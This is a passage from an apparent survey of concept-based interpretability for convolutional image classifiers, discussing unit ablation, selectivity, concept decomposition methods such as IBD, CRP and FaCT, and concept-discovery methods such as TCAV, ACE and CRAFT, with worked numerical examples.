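Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing a network's more selective units did not tend to do more damage than removing others, as would be expected if the network relied mostly on them. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed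 no relationship. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They warned that trying to understand a network through its highly selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging the damage over all classes hides what a unit does. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A loss of 50 points on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

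For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, accuracy will usually fall on at least one even if the unit has no special role, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in the layer for comparison. Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did.

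They confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less. But removing a more selective unit did more damage to the class it affected most. A high IoU with a concept also predicted this damage, though less strongly. They then used each unit's IoU with every concept to predict which class its removal would hurt most. The prediction was right for 39% of the units in networks not used to fit it, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. A unit's IoU with concepts therefore gives some information about what the unit does.

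The two studies therefore agree on their shared measurements but draw different conclusions from them. Damage per class is more relevant than average performance for explaining a single prediction, because the user wants to know why the network chose "ski resort". *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none.

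Class selectivity also differs from matching a concept. A unit that detects trees perfectly would have a selectivity of only about (6 − 3)/(6 + 3), or 0.33, if its average activation were 6 in half of the scene classes and 0 in the rest. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it.

### Training networks to be less selective

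Ablation can only show what happens when a trained network loses a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs selective units in the first place. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{mean selectivity}$$

Training penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

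This does not contradict the ski-resort result. The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify accurately without selective units. It doesn't show that a given classifier doesn't use the ones it has, and a network that has learned to use them fails when they are removed.

The penalty might also have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective combination. Across the whole network, these combinations also became less selective, but in the last two convolutional layers they stayed about as selective no matter how strong the penalty was. In the last convolutional layer, which the ski-resort experiment used, combinations of units may therefore still carry class information even when single units lose it.

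In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of removing selective units depends on their depth in the network, which resolves part of the dispute. They removed units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, either in order of selectivity or at random. Random removal did more damage in the early and intermediate blocks, as the earlier work would suggest, but removing the selective units did more damage in the last block.

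They also found that penalising selectivity from the start of training made their network significantly less accurate, whereas Leavitt and Morcos had improved a smaller network this way. Depth doesn't explain this conflict. Starting the penalty after five passes through the training data had little effect on accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the earlier layers help at the beginning of training and are mostly no longer needed by the end. This early benefit may occur only with larger networks and datasets, which would reconcile the two results, but neither study tests that.

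### What zeroing a unit cannot show

A unit can matter even if removing it doesn't change the prediction, because another unit may have the same effect. Suppose two snow units each add 4 to the score for "ski resort", and the score for "quarry" is 3. Removing either snow unit leaves a score of 4, so the prediction stays the same. Removing both leaves a score of 0, and the prediction changes to "quarry". Removing one unit at a time and counting correct answers would therefore make both units seem unimportant.

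Removing several units together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selective units looked unimportant when removed one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed groups. Bau and colleagues also removed groups, but they ranked the units individually, so they could have missed pairs that replace each other. For ski resorts, though, removing the top 20 units left accuracy barely above chance, so the other 492 contained no adequate backup.

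Interactions between units can also make them look more important than they are. Suppose a later unit adds the outputs of a snow unit and a chalet unit, subtracts 5, and replaces a negative result with zero. If both outputs are 4, the result is 3. Removing either unit lowers the result to 0, so the two losses add up to 6, twice the original result. The drop in the score from ablating a single unit therefore can't be treated as that unit's share of the score.

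Zero may also be an unnatural value for a unit that is active in almost every picture. Setting its output to zero gives the later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. If a unit is usually inactive, zero just means that the concept is absent. Replacing the output with its average is an alternative, but Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because the average weakly signals the concept even in pictures without it.

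*What is Missing?* (2026) studies units that are active because a concept is absent, and tests them by inserting the concept into a picture. The inserted concept had a markedly stronger inhibitory effect. Setting such a unit to zero resembles adding the concept to the picture rather than removing it, and a label based on what the activating pictures contain would not show this.

### Attacks on a classifier, and trees in a generator

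An adversarial attack changes a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Bau and colleagues used such an attack to make the network classify a picture of a ski resort, which it had classified correctly, as a bedroom, and compared the units before and after. The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active. Units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture showed none of these things. Over 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important to the original class or the target class.

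This fits the ablation results but adds only modest support, because an attack has to change the class scores and can do so only through units that affect them. The attack also shows a limit of the labels, since the snow is still visible in the altered picture. The unit must respond to some pattern that usually accompanies snow and that tiny pixel changes can disrupt.

Bau and colleagues also tested units in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turned random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and the parts that trees had hidden came into view. When they forced 20 door units on, doors appeared on walls, especially over existing windows, but almost never in trees or the sky. They chose the units by their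 labels rather than by the effect of removing them, so this experiment tests the labels more directly than the ski-resort experiment does. However, these units help to draw objects, and a classifier's units may not work the same way. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute to trees.

### Tests that remove the concept

To attribute a prediction to snow, researchers need to show that the snow in the picture activates the unit and that the unit's activation raises the class score. Ablation tests only the unit's effect on the score. Several studies from 2026 edit the picture to test its effect.

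Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to erase the object that a unit is named after while keeping the rest of the scene. When they erased a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding unit's activation dropped to almost zero. The generator sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves traces of the edit, so a unit that stays active may still have the right label.

*OCCAM* (2026) alters the image instead of the network's units. It erases a concept from the picture, fills the gap, and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls. It found usable concept regions in 99.6% of images, against 82.0% for CE-FAM, a competing method, and erasing its regions lowered the scores more than erasing CE-FAM's. A fall in the score shows that the erased object mattered to the prediction, but not how the network processed it.

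A highly active unit can lower a class score. To choose which units to remove, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore grouped the units of a ResNet-50 by their estimated effect on the output instead of by their activations. Removing about 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's classes, disabling a class took fewer removals when units were chosen this way than when they were chosen by activation. A unit that responds strongly and reliably to a class may therefore not be one that the class depends on.

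*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels by how strongly they were associated with the cat's tail in a single picture of a Birman. With 70% of the channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the tail channels were removed last. The same ranking also worked for other pictures of the breed.

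If a concept is spread over several units, researchers can remove its direction instead. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this changes the activations $a$ to

$$a'=a-(a\cdot w)\,w$$

so that nothing along $w$ remains and everything at right angles to it stays the same. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this to find the concepts that decide between two similar classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing its two top-ranked concepts generally changed the margin between the classes more than removing those chosen by a baseline.

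*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports that removing the ten most influential concepts changed CLIP's prediction for 16.9% of 5,000 pictures, while removing ten random ones changed it for 1.4%. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies concepts that affect the output. But five out of six predictions stayed the same without the top ten concepts, so those concepts are far from a complete explanation.

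Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, combine both kinds of test and avoid the problem of unnatural zeros. They run the network on a picture and on an edited copy without some visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. In one layer, they then replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the edited copy, and let the network finish. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

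$$W=\frac{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{swapped}}}{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{edited}}}$$

where each $z$ is the score of the originally predicted class. If the score is 10 for the original, 6 for the edited copy and 7 after the swap, *W* is 3/4.

The swap removed most of the effect in early layers but usually stopped working in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. In a ResNet-50, this happened for 91% of the cues in one dataset and 86% in another, typically about 60% to 65% of the way through the network.

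The result is compatible with the ski-resort experiment because Bau and colleagues switched off a unit at every position, while Wang and Lu replaced all the units at some positions. But it means that in a late layer, the positions over the ski slope may no longer contain all the information the network has extracted from the snow. Swapping one labelled unit's whole activation map would show how much of the snow's effect passes through that unit, which neither experiment measures.

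## How is one prediction divided among concepts?

Switching off units can show that a decision depends on them, but the drops in score may not add up to the score itself. A score is easy to divide exactly only where it is a weighted sum. Many CNNs compute each class score this way in their last step, after averaging each map of the last convolutional layer down to one number.

### Ranking the labelled units

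Zhou and colleagues used a sum of this kind in their extended account of network dissection. They treated the last-layer activations of a trained network as a description of each picture, and trained a linear classifier on these descriptions to recognise actions such as gardening and fishing. The score of an action is

$$s=\sum_n w_n x_n$$

where $x_n$ is the total activation of unit *n* over the picture and $w_n$ is the classifier's weight for that unit. Each product $w_n x_n$ is one unit's contribution. The researchers ranked the labelled units by this product and marked where in the picture the top ones were active.

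The top units were labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant for one photograph classified as "gardening", and person, tree, river and water for one classified as "fishing". The ranking can also suggest why a prediction is wrong. The classifier misclassified another gardening picture as "cutting vegetables", and one of the top units had responded to the ground as if it were a table.

Although the products are exact, the labels describe them only approximately. A product includes all of a unit's activation, whereas the label describes only the strongest 0.5%, so the "plate" unit may have contributed to "gardening" through weak responses to something else. The explanation omits units without a label, however much they contribute, and a concept spread over several units appears only in fragments.

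### Splitting the class weights

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, replace the single units with concept directions. Their method, IBD for short, starts from the weights that the last layer gives its units for one class. These weights form a vector $w$. If $a$ is the list of averaged activations and $b$ a constant, the class score is $w\cdot a+b$. IBD rewrites the weights as a sum of concept directions $q_i$ with positive coefficients $s_i$, plus a remainder $r$:

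$$w=s_1q_1+\dots+s_nq_n+r$$

Multiplying both sides by the activations splits the score in the same way:

$$w\cdot a+b=s_1(q_1\cdot a)+\dots+s_n(q_n\cdot a)+r\cdot a+b$$

Each term $s_i(q_i\cdot a)$ is the contribution of one concept, and the residual $r\cdot a$ is the part that the chosen concepts leave unexplained. The equation holds exactly for any choice of directions, because $r$ is whatever is left over, but a better choice makes the residual smaller.

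The directions come from 660 objects and parts in Broden, the labelled collection used for network dissection. For each concept, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from the activations at one position whether the concept is present there. They used 20 negative examples for every positive one, and five times added negative examples that were hard to classify. The concept's direction is the classifier's weight vector, centred and scaled to length 1.

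To choose concepts for a class, IBD tries every concept on the list and keeps the one that leaves the shortest remainder. It then tries adding each remaining concept, recalculates all the coefficients, and again keeps the best. The coefficients must stay positive because "this looks like a garden because it lacks a sofa" is hard to make sense of. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a concept it has accepted, so it can miss a better combination.

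Each class has one set of coefficients for all pictures, so the coefficients can also be used to compare networks. For "shoe shop", all the networks gave weight to "shoe", but VGG-16 also weighted "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet also weighted "glass" and "check-in desk".

IBD also draws a heat map for each concept by computing $s_i(q_i\cdot a)$ at every position before averaging. These maps and the residual's map add up to the ordinary CAM heat map. For networks with several fully connected layers, IBD splits the averaged gradients of Grad-CAM instead. Those gradients depend on the picture, so IBD has to choose concepts separately for each picture, and the pieces add up to the Grad-CAM map rather than to the class score.

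### A garden with three units

Suppose a layer has three units, and their weights for "topiary garden" are (4, 3, 2). The concept list has three directions: hedge (0.6, 0.8, 0), flower (1, 0, 0) and sofa (0, 0, −1). If each were used alone, the best coefficient would be 4.8 for hedge, 4 for flower and −2 for sofa. Hedge leaves the shortest remainder, so the search picks it first. Adding flower changes the coefficients to 3.75 for hedge and 1.75 for flower, and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). A coefficient of −2 for sofa would remove this remainder, but IBD doesn't allow negative coefficients.

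Two photographs then get these explanations (leaving out the constant $b$):

| Activations | Hedge | Flower | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 3) | 10.5 (52.5%) | 3.5 (17.5%) | 6 (30%) | 20 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 18.75 (78%) | 5.25 (22%) | 0 | 24 |

The activations of the second photograph are exactly five times the hedge direction, so a picture of nothing but hedge could produce them. "Flower" still gets 22% of the score because the hedge and flower directions overlap, and whatever activates the first unit counts partly toward each. A concept can therefore receive a contribution without being in the picture.

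### Tails and sheep in a topiary garden

Zhou and colleagues illustrate IBD with a photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden:

| Component | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% |
| Tail | 6.60% |
| Brush | 5.72% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% |
| Sheep | 4.53% |
| Flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

Hedge is the largest named contribution, but the residual is more than twice as large, so it would be wrong to say that the network chose "topiary garden" mainly because of the hedge. This example is also favourable, since the average residual was 65.9% for a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the explained concepts. They add that even a vast list of concepts might not bring the residual close to zero, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

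Some of the evidence in a 46% residual may still come from hedges, palms and the other named concepts. In the three-unit example, the third unit might also respond to hedges, and the hedge would then produce part of the residual. A residual of zero would not prove that the explanation is right. In a layer of 512 units, 660 directions are normally enough to rebuild any set of weights exactly if all of them can have positive or negative coefficients, and even random directions could do this. The percentages are informative only because IBD uses few concepts and only positive coefficients. Comparing them with the percentages from randomly drawn directions would show how informative they are.

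"Tail" and "sheep" together receive 11% of the score, or about a fifth of the named part. The network may have learned to look for animal outlines, since gardeners clip bushes into animals, but the search could return these labels even if it had not. If the list has no word for a clipped bush, IBD uses whichever unused directions shorten the remainder most. Sheep are often photographed in fields, so the "sheep" direction may respond to any rounded shape on grass. It may also detect sheep poorly, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many Broden concepts are harder to learn than the scenes they are meant to explain.

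Zhou and colleagues are more inclined to blame the network. In their examples, "airplane" contributes to VGG-16's correct prediction of "crosswalk", and "sofa" contributes to "market". They suggest that VGG-16 may be right for the wrong reasons, since ResNet-18 gave the same answers with more relevant concepts. But their concept classifiers were also less accurate on VGG-16's activations than on ResNet-18's (a mean average precision of 0.691 against 0.784, where 1 is perfect), so the strange labels could come from the network's reasoning or from worse directions. Erasing the supposed sheep from the picture, or looking at the pictures that score highest along the "sheep" direction, would help to decide which. Without such a test, I would read "sheep" as the name of a direction and not as something the network detected.

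Labelled attributes may never fully explain a complex model, so *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, 2022) explains what it can with a weighted sum of attributes and represents the rest with a small set of unnamed features. Researchers can examine these features to see what information the attributes missed. The same set can also carry over to other models trained on the same underlying features.

### What raters thought of the explanations

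Zhou and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people find IBD's explanations convincing. Raters saw two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and judged on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had up to four heat maps, reduced to their top 20% of pixels, with concept names where the method supplied them. The predictions came from AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all trained on scenes. For each pair of methods compared on one network, the researchers collected 200 ratings from at least 40 people.

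On every network tested, raters on average found IBD more reasonable than CAM, Grad-CAM and explanations built from labelled units. These ratings measure how plausible an explanation is, which can differ from how faithful it is to the network. One rater preferred IBD because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room". By that standard, deleting "tail" and "sheep" from an explanation would improve it, even if the network relied on them.

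In a second experiment, raters compared ResNet-50 with another network that had given the same answer for the same picture. They judged which network was more trustworthy from a single pair of explanations, both produced by the same method. With IBD, they tended to favour ResNet-50 over the weaker networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. IBD did better than CAM, but only about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better. When the other network was a mirror-image copy of ResNet-50, raters mostly judged the two equal, correctly.

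This experiment is more informative because the better network is known in advance. But the concept classifiers were also most accurate on ResNet-50 (0.804, against 0.625 on AlexNet), so its explanations probably contained fewer odd labels for that reason alone. Raters may have responded to the quality of the labels as much as to the network's reasoning.

### Passing a prediction back through one unit

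IBD works best on the last layer. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), a method from 2023, can divide a prediction among the units of almost any layer. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit *j* has received a share $R_j$ of the score, it passes

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

to unit *i* in the layer below, where $z_{ij}$ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*'s input and $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions. Suppose a unit has a share of 6, and its input consisted of 3 from a fur unit and 1 from an eye unit. The fur unit then receives 4.5 and the eye unit 1.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels, where it forms a single heat map for the whole prediction.

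CRP modifies this process at a chosen layer, where it keeps one unit's share, sets the shares of all the others to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The result is a heat map of how much each pixel contributed through that unit, and its values add up to the unit's share of the score. To show what the unit detects, CRP displays other pictures in which the unit had a large share. These can differ from the pictures that activate it most.

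An ordinary heat map for a photograph of a northern flicker marked mainly the bird's head. CRP separated a unit for red spots and a unit for black eyes, both on the head, from units for dotted textures on the body. CRP needs no list of concepts, which avoids errors such as labeling a bush as a sheep because the list lacks the word "bush". But a person has to look at each unit's example pictures and decide what they have in common.

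The shares can also distinguish units that respond to similar things. Several units in a VGG-16 responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. The units for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a unit for keyboard layouts did the opposite. Network dissection could give all of these units the same label, and their activation maps would not show the difference.

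Proportional sharing makes the contributions add up, but a unit's contribution still isn't the effect of removing it. In the earlier example, a later unit received 4 from a snow unit and 4 from a chalet unit and output 3. Proportional sharing gives each input 1.5, but removing either one would reduce the output to 0. The 1.5 is a valid share of the output, but we can't use it to predict how much the output would fall if the snow were not there.

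### Contributions that have to add up

More recent work examines when a division is exact and tries to reduce the part of the prediction it leaves out. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two directions, one for measuring how much of the concept is present and one for the pattern the concept adds to the activations. Using two directions can remove the false detection of flower in the three-unit example. If the flower detector does not respond to the hedge direction, the activations (3, 4, 0) contain 5 units of hedge and no flower. Each unit of hedge raises the score by 4.8, so hedge receives all 24 points.

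The method compares each picture with an artificial baseline that the network is highly uncertain about. A concept's contribution is the difference between its amount in the picture and in the baseline, multiplied by its effect on the score, which is the same for every picture. The full sum also includes a residual and a correction for directions that training has not learned perfectly. Part of the prediction therefore belongs to no concept, and the method reports that part separately.

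Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out how far such a sum can be from the real score. They consider methods that convert a layer's activations into amounts of each concept and then rebuild the activations from those amounts. Two things can go wrong. The network may give a different score when it receives the rebuilt activations, and the concepts' contributions may fail to add up to that new score. The total error is at most the sum of these two errors:

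$$\text{error of the explanation}\le\text{rebuilding error in the score}+\text{adding-up error}$$

Each error is a root mean square over many pictures. In the three-unit example, rebuilding (2, 2, 3) from hedge and flower alone gives (2, 2, 0). The score falls from 20 to 14, so the rebuilding error is 6. The contributions add up to 14, so the adding-up error is zero.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the adding-up error is always zero if the rebuilding step and the rest of the network are both linear, as they are for a class score computed directly from the last layer. Three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution then give the same result: adding the concept to an empty baseline, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its amount by its gradient. If the rebuilding is also perfect, the contributions and a constant add up to the original score. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery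 makes the rebuilding perfect by keeping whatever its concepts miss as an extra component, much as IBD does.

When the activations aren't rebuilt perfectly, the error in the class's score is at most the error in the activations times the length of the class's weight vector. This limit held in every test the researchers ran on a ResNet-50, using five ways of finding concepts and between 5 and 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the real error was about a quarter of the limit. But with a nonlinear rebuilding step, the limit on the total error was 100 to 1,000 times too high, so it guarantees almost nothing in practice. Kůr and colleagues stress that their results don't show whether the concepts mean anything to people.

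Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the rebuilding error by changing the network. They insert a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations from a few active concepts, and let the later layers use only the rebuilt version. Information that the autoencoder loses can't affect the prediction, so the explanation has no residual. The other layers are of a type called B-cos, which has no constant terms and replaces ReLU with

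$$\text{output}=(w\cdot x)\,|\cos(w,x)|^{B-1}$$

Here $w$ has length 1, and $\cos(w,x)$ measures how closely the input $x$ points in the direction of $w$. For any one picture, the cosine is a fixed number, so the whole network amounts to a weighted sum. The class score can therefore be divided exactly among the concepts, and each concept's activation among the pixels. In one example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

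Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with B-cos networks without the autoencoder. The loss is small, but the explanation applies to the rebuilt network, so a FaCT version of an existing classifier can't show why the original made a mistake.

Even here, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than the concept's contribution, because removal also changes the cosine. With $B=2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (3, 4), the output is 5, and the first input contributes 1.8 of it. Without that input, the output is 2.56, a drop of 2.44. The contributions are still useful for ranking concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contribution, the class score and the accuracy fell faster than with other measures of importance. Part of the sharp fall in one early layer came from a few concepts that contribute to every decision, but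 deletion by contribution still produced a faster fall than the other measures when the researchers protected those concepts.

The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate the concepts, and they found them far more interpretable than the single units of a B-cos network. Naming the concepts remains a separate problem. To explain why a basketball picture was classified as "volleyball", the researchers looked at the concepts that contributed to both scores, which they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. CLIP-Dissect matched the first two with "balls" and "jerseys", but its best match for the person with a shirt was "rugby", and for the limbs it was "flexible".

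## How are concepts found by cutting images into pieces?

IBD divides a class score among concepts taken from a labelled collection. Researchers can also find concepts without such a collection by cutting images into pieces and looking for pieces that recur and affect the class score.

### Removing pieces until the answer changes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, removed pieces from photographs to find out how little of a picture a classifier needs to recognise the scene. The classifier was an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Starting with a photograph that it classified correctly, they removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct class's score least. They repeated this until the network gave a wrong answer. The picture left just before the mistake contains roughly the minimum that the network needs.

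Software cut up the pictures in the first version of the experiment. To count which objects remained, the researchers then used photographs in which people had outlined the objects:

| Scene | Objects that remained (share of images) |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed (87%), wall (28%), window (21%) |
| Art gallery | painting (81%), picture (58%) |
| Amusement park | carousel (75%), ride (64%), roller coaster (50%) |
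| Bookstore | bookcase (96%), books (68%), shelves (67%) |

The network had learned from scene labels alone, so this was early evidence that it recognises scenes by their objects. But one object, like one unit, can compensate for the removal of another. If a lamp and a window add equally to the score for "bedroom", the search may remove the lamp and then have to keep the window.

### Testing a concept with example pictures

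The minimal pictures explain one photograph at a time. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests a concept across a whole class. The user defines the concept by collecting pictures of it, such as photographs of striped objects for "striped", and adds a set of random photographs for contrast. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets in one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. It is a concept direction like those in *Net2Vec*.

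TCAV then asks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class. For a picture *x* with activations $f(x)$, the sensitivity of the score $h_k$ of class *k* is

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. If four zebra photographs have sensitivities to "striped" of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −2, the score is 0.75, even though the average sensitivity is negative. The score measures how consistently a concept counts in favour of a class, not how strongly. This matters most in the last layer of a network that ends in a weighted sum, where the gradient is the same for every picture. The score there can only be 0 or 1, so even a weak concept can score 1.

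In two widely used CNNs, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for recognizing fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells. For the dumbbell test, they needed only 30 pictures of each concept from an image search. The networks also associated the concept "female" with aprons, although no class label mentions gender.

To check TCAV against a known answer, four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were always correct in one training set and increasingly unreliable in the others. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how far each had relied on the caption. All four recognised cabs mainly by the picture itself, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

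Fifty people looked at heat maps for two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption was more important. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a poor result for the heat maps, but the participants did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't compare how well people understand the two methods.

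TCAV scores can help explain a network's errors. One network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe), and often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). TCAV gave a fairly high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for mild cases.

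A concept direction also picks up whatever else the examples share. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore come from the clothing.

### Letting the pieces form the concepts

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this limit with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which collects the example pictures by cutting up images of the class. For each class they wanted to explain, they took these steps:

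1. They cut 50 images of the class into patches of similar pixels. They did this three times per image, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. They enlarged each piece to the network's input size, filled the empty space with grey, and recorded its activations in a late layer.
3. They sorted the pieces into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, using k-means, and kept the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each cluster. They also discarded small clusters and clusters whose pieces came from only a few images.
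4. They treated each remaining cluster as a concept and computed its TCAV score, using the pieces as the examples.

The first step produces 7,250 pieces per class, and the third keeps at most 1,000 of them, so the explanation leaves out at least 86%. Many of these are duplicates or meaningless fragments, but a rare concept that matters in a few images would be lost too.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, another CNN. For recognizing police vans, the police logo was important but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. The researchers found jerseys in 48 of 50 training pictures of basketball, so a network could learn to rely on jerseys without learning to recognize the ball.

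People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants had to pick the odd one out of six images, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones from Broden. In another test, they saw four pieces from one cluster beside four random pieces from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They agreed less on what to call the concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym.

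To test importance, the researchers added and removed concepts in 1,000 new images. The five most important concepts were enough to reach about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked clusters matter together, but weaker evidence about any single cluster, particularly as the largest pieces can contain most of an object.

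ACE can also split one concept into several. For example, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similar scores. The network may represent them differently, or the clustering may have separated them needlessly. Some clusters were incoherent, but none of these ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes.

### Mixtures instead of clusters

K-means assigns every piece to exactly one cluster, which is awkward for a piece that shows both snow and trees. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, represent each piece as a mixture of concepts instead. They collect images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, because leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias. They then cut square crops from the images and average each crop's activations over all positions, which gives one row of a matrix $A$. Non-negative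 matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this matrix by a product of two smaller ones:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UW^T\rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. For example, if a layer had three units, a crop of snow might have activations of (4, 0, 2) and a crop of firs (0, 3, 0). A crop that is half snow and half firs would then have (2, 1.5, 1), the sum of half of each direction. The amounts cannot be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

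To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and let the network compute the class score $Y$. After many repetitions, they compute the total Sobol index of concept *i*:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of every concept except *i*. The index is the share of the variation in the score that would remain, on average, if those multipliers stayed fixed.

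A Sobol index measures a share of the score's variance, not of the score itself. If snow contributes 6 and trees contribute 2, and the network adds them, snow accounts for 75% of the score. Variance grows with the square of a contribution, so the indices are 36/40 = 0.9 for snow and 4/40 = 0.1 for trees. If the network multiplies the two amounts, each index is 4/7, and together they exceed 1 because both include the interaction. The index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score, but unlike the TCAV score, it measures the size of the effect and doesn't depend on a gradient at a single point.

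Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts from the rebuilt activations, starting with the most important. The class score fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol indices than by TCAV scores. Sobol indices have an advantage in this test because they are also calculated by reducing the amounts of concepts in rebuilt activations.

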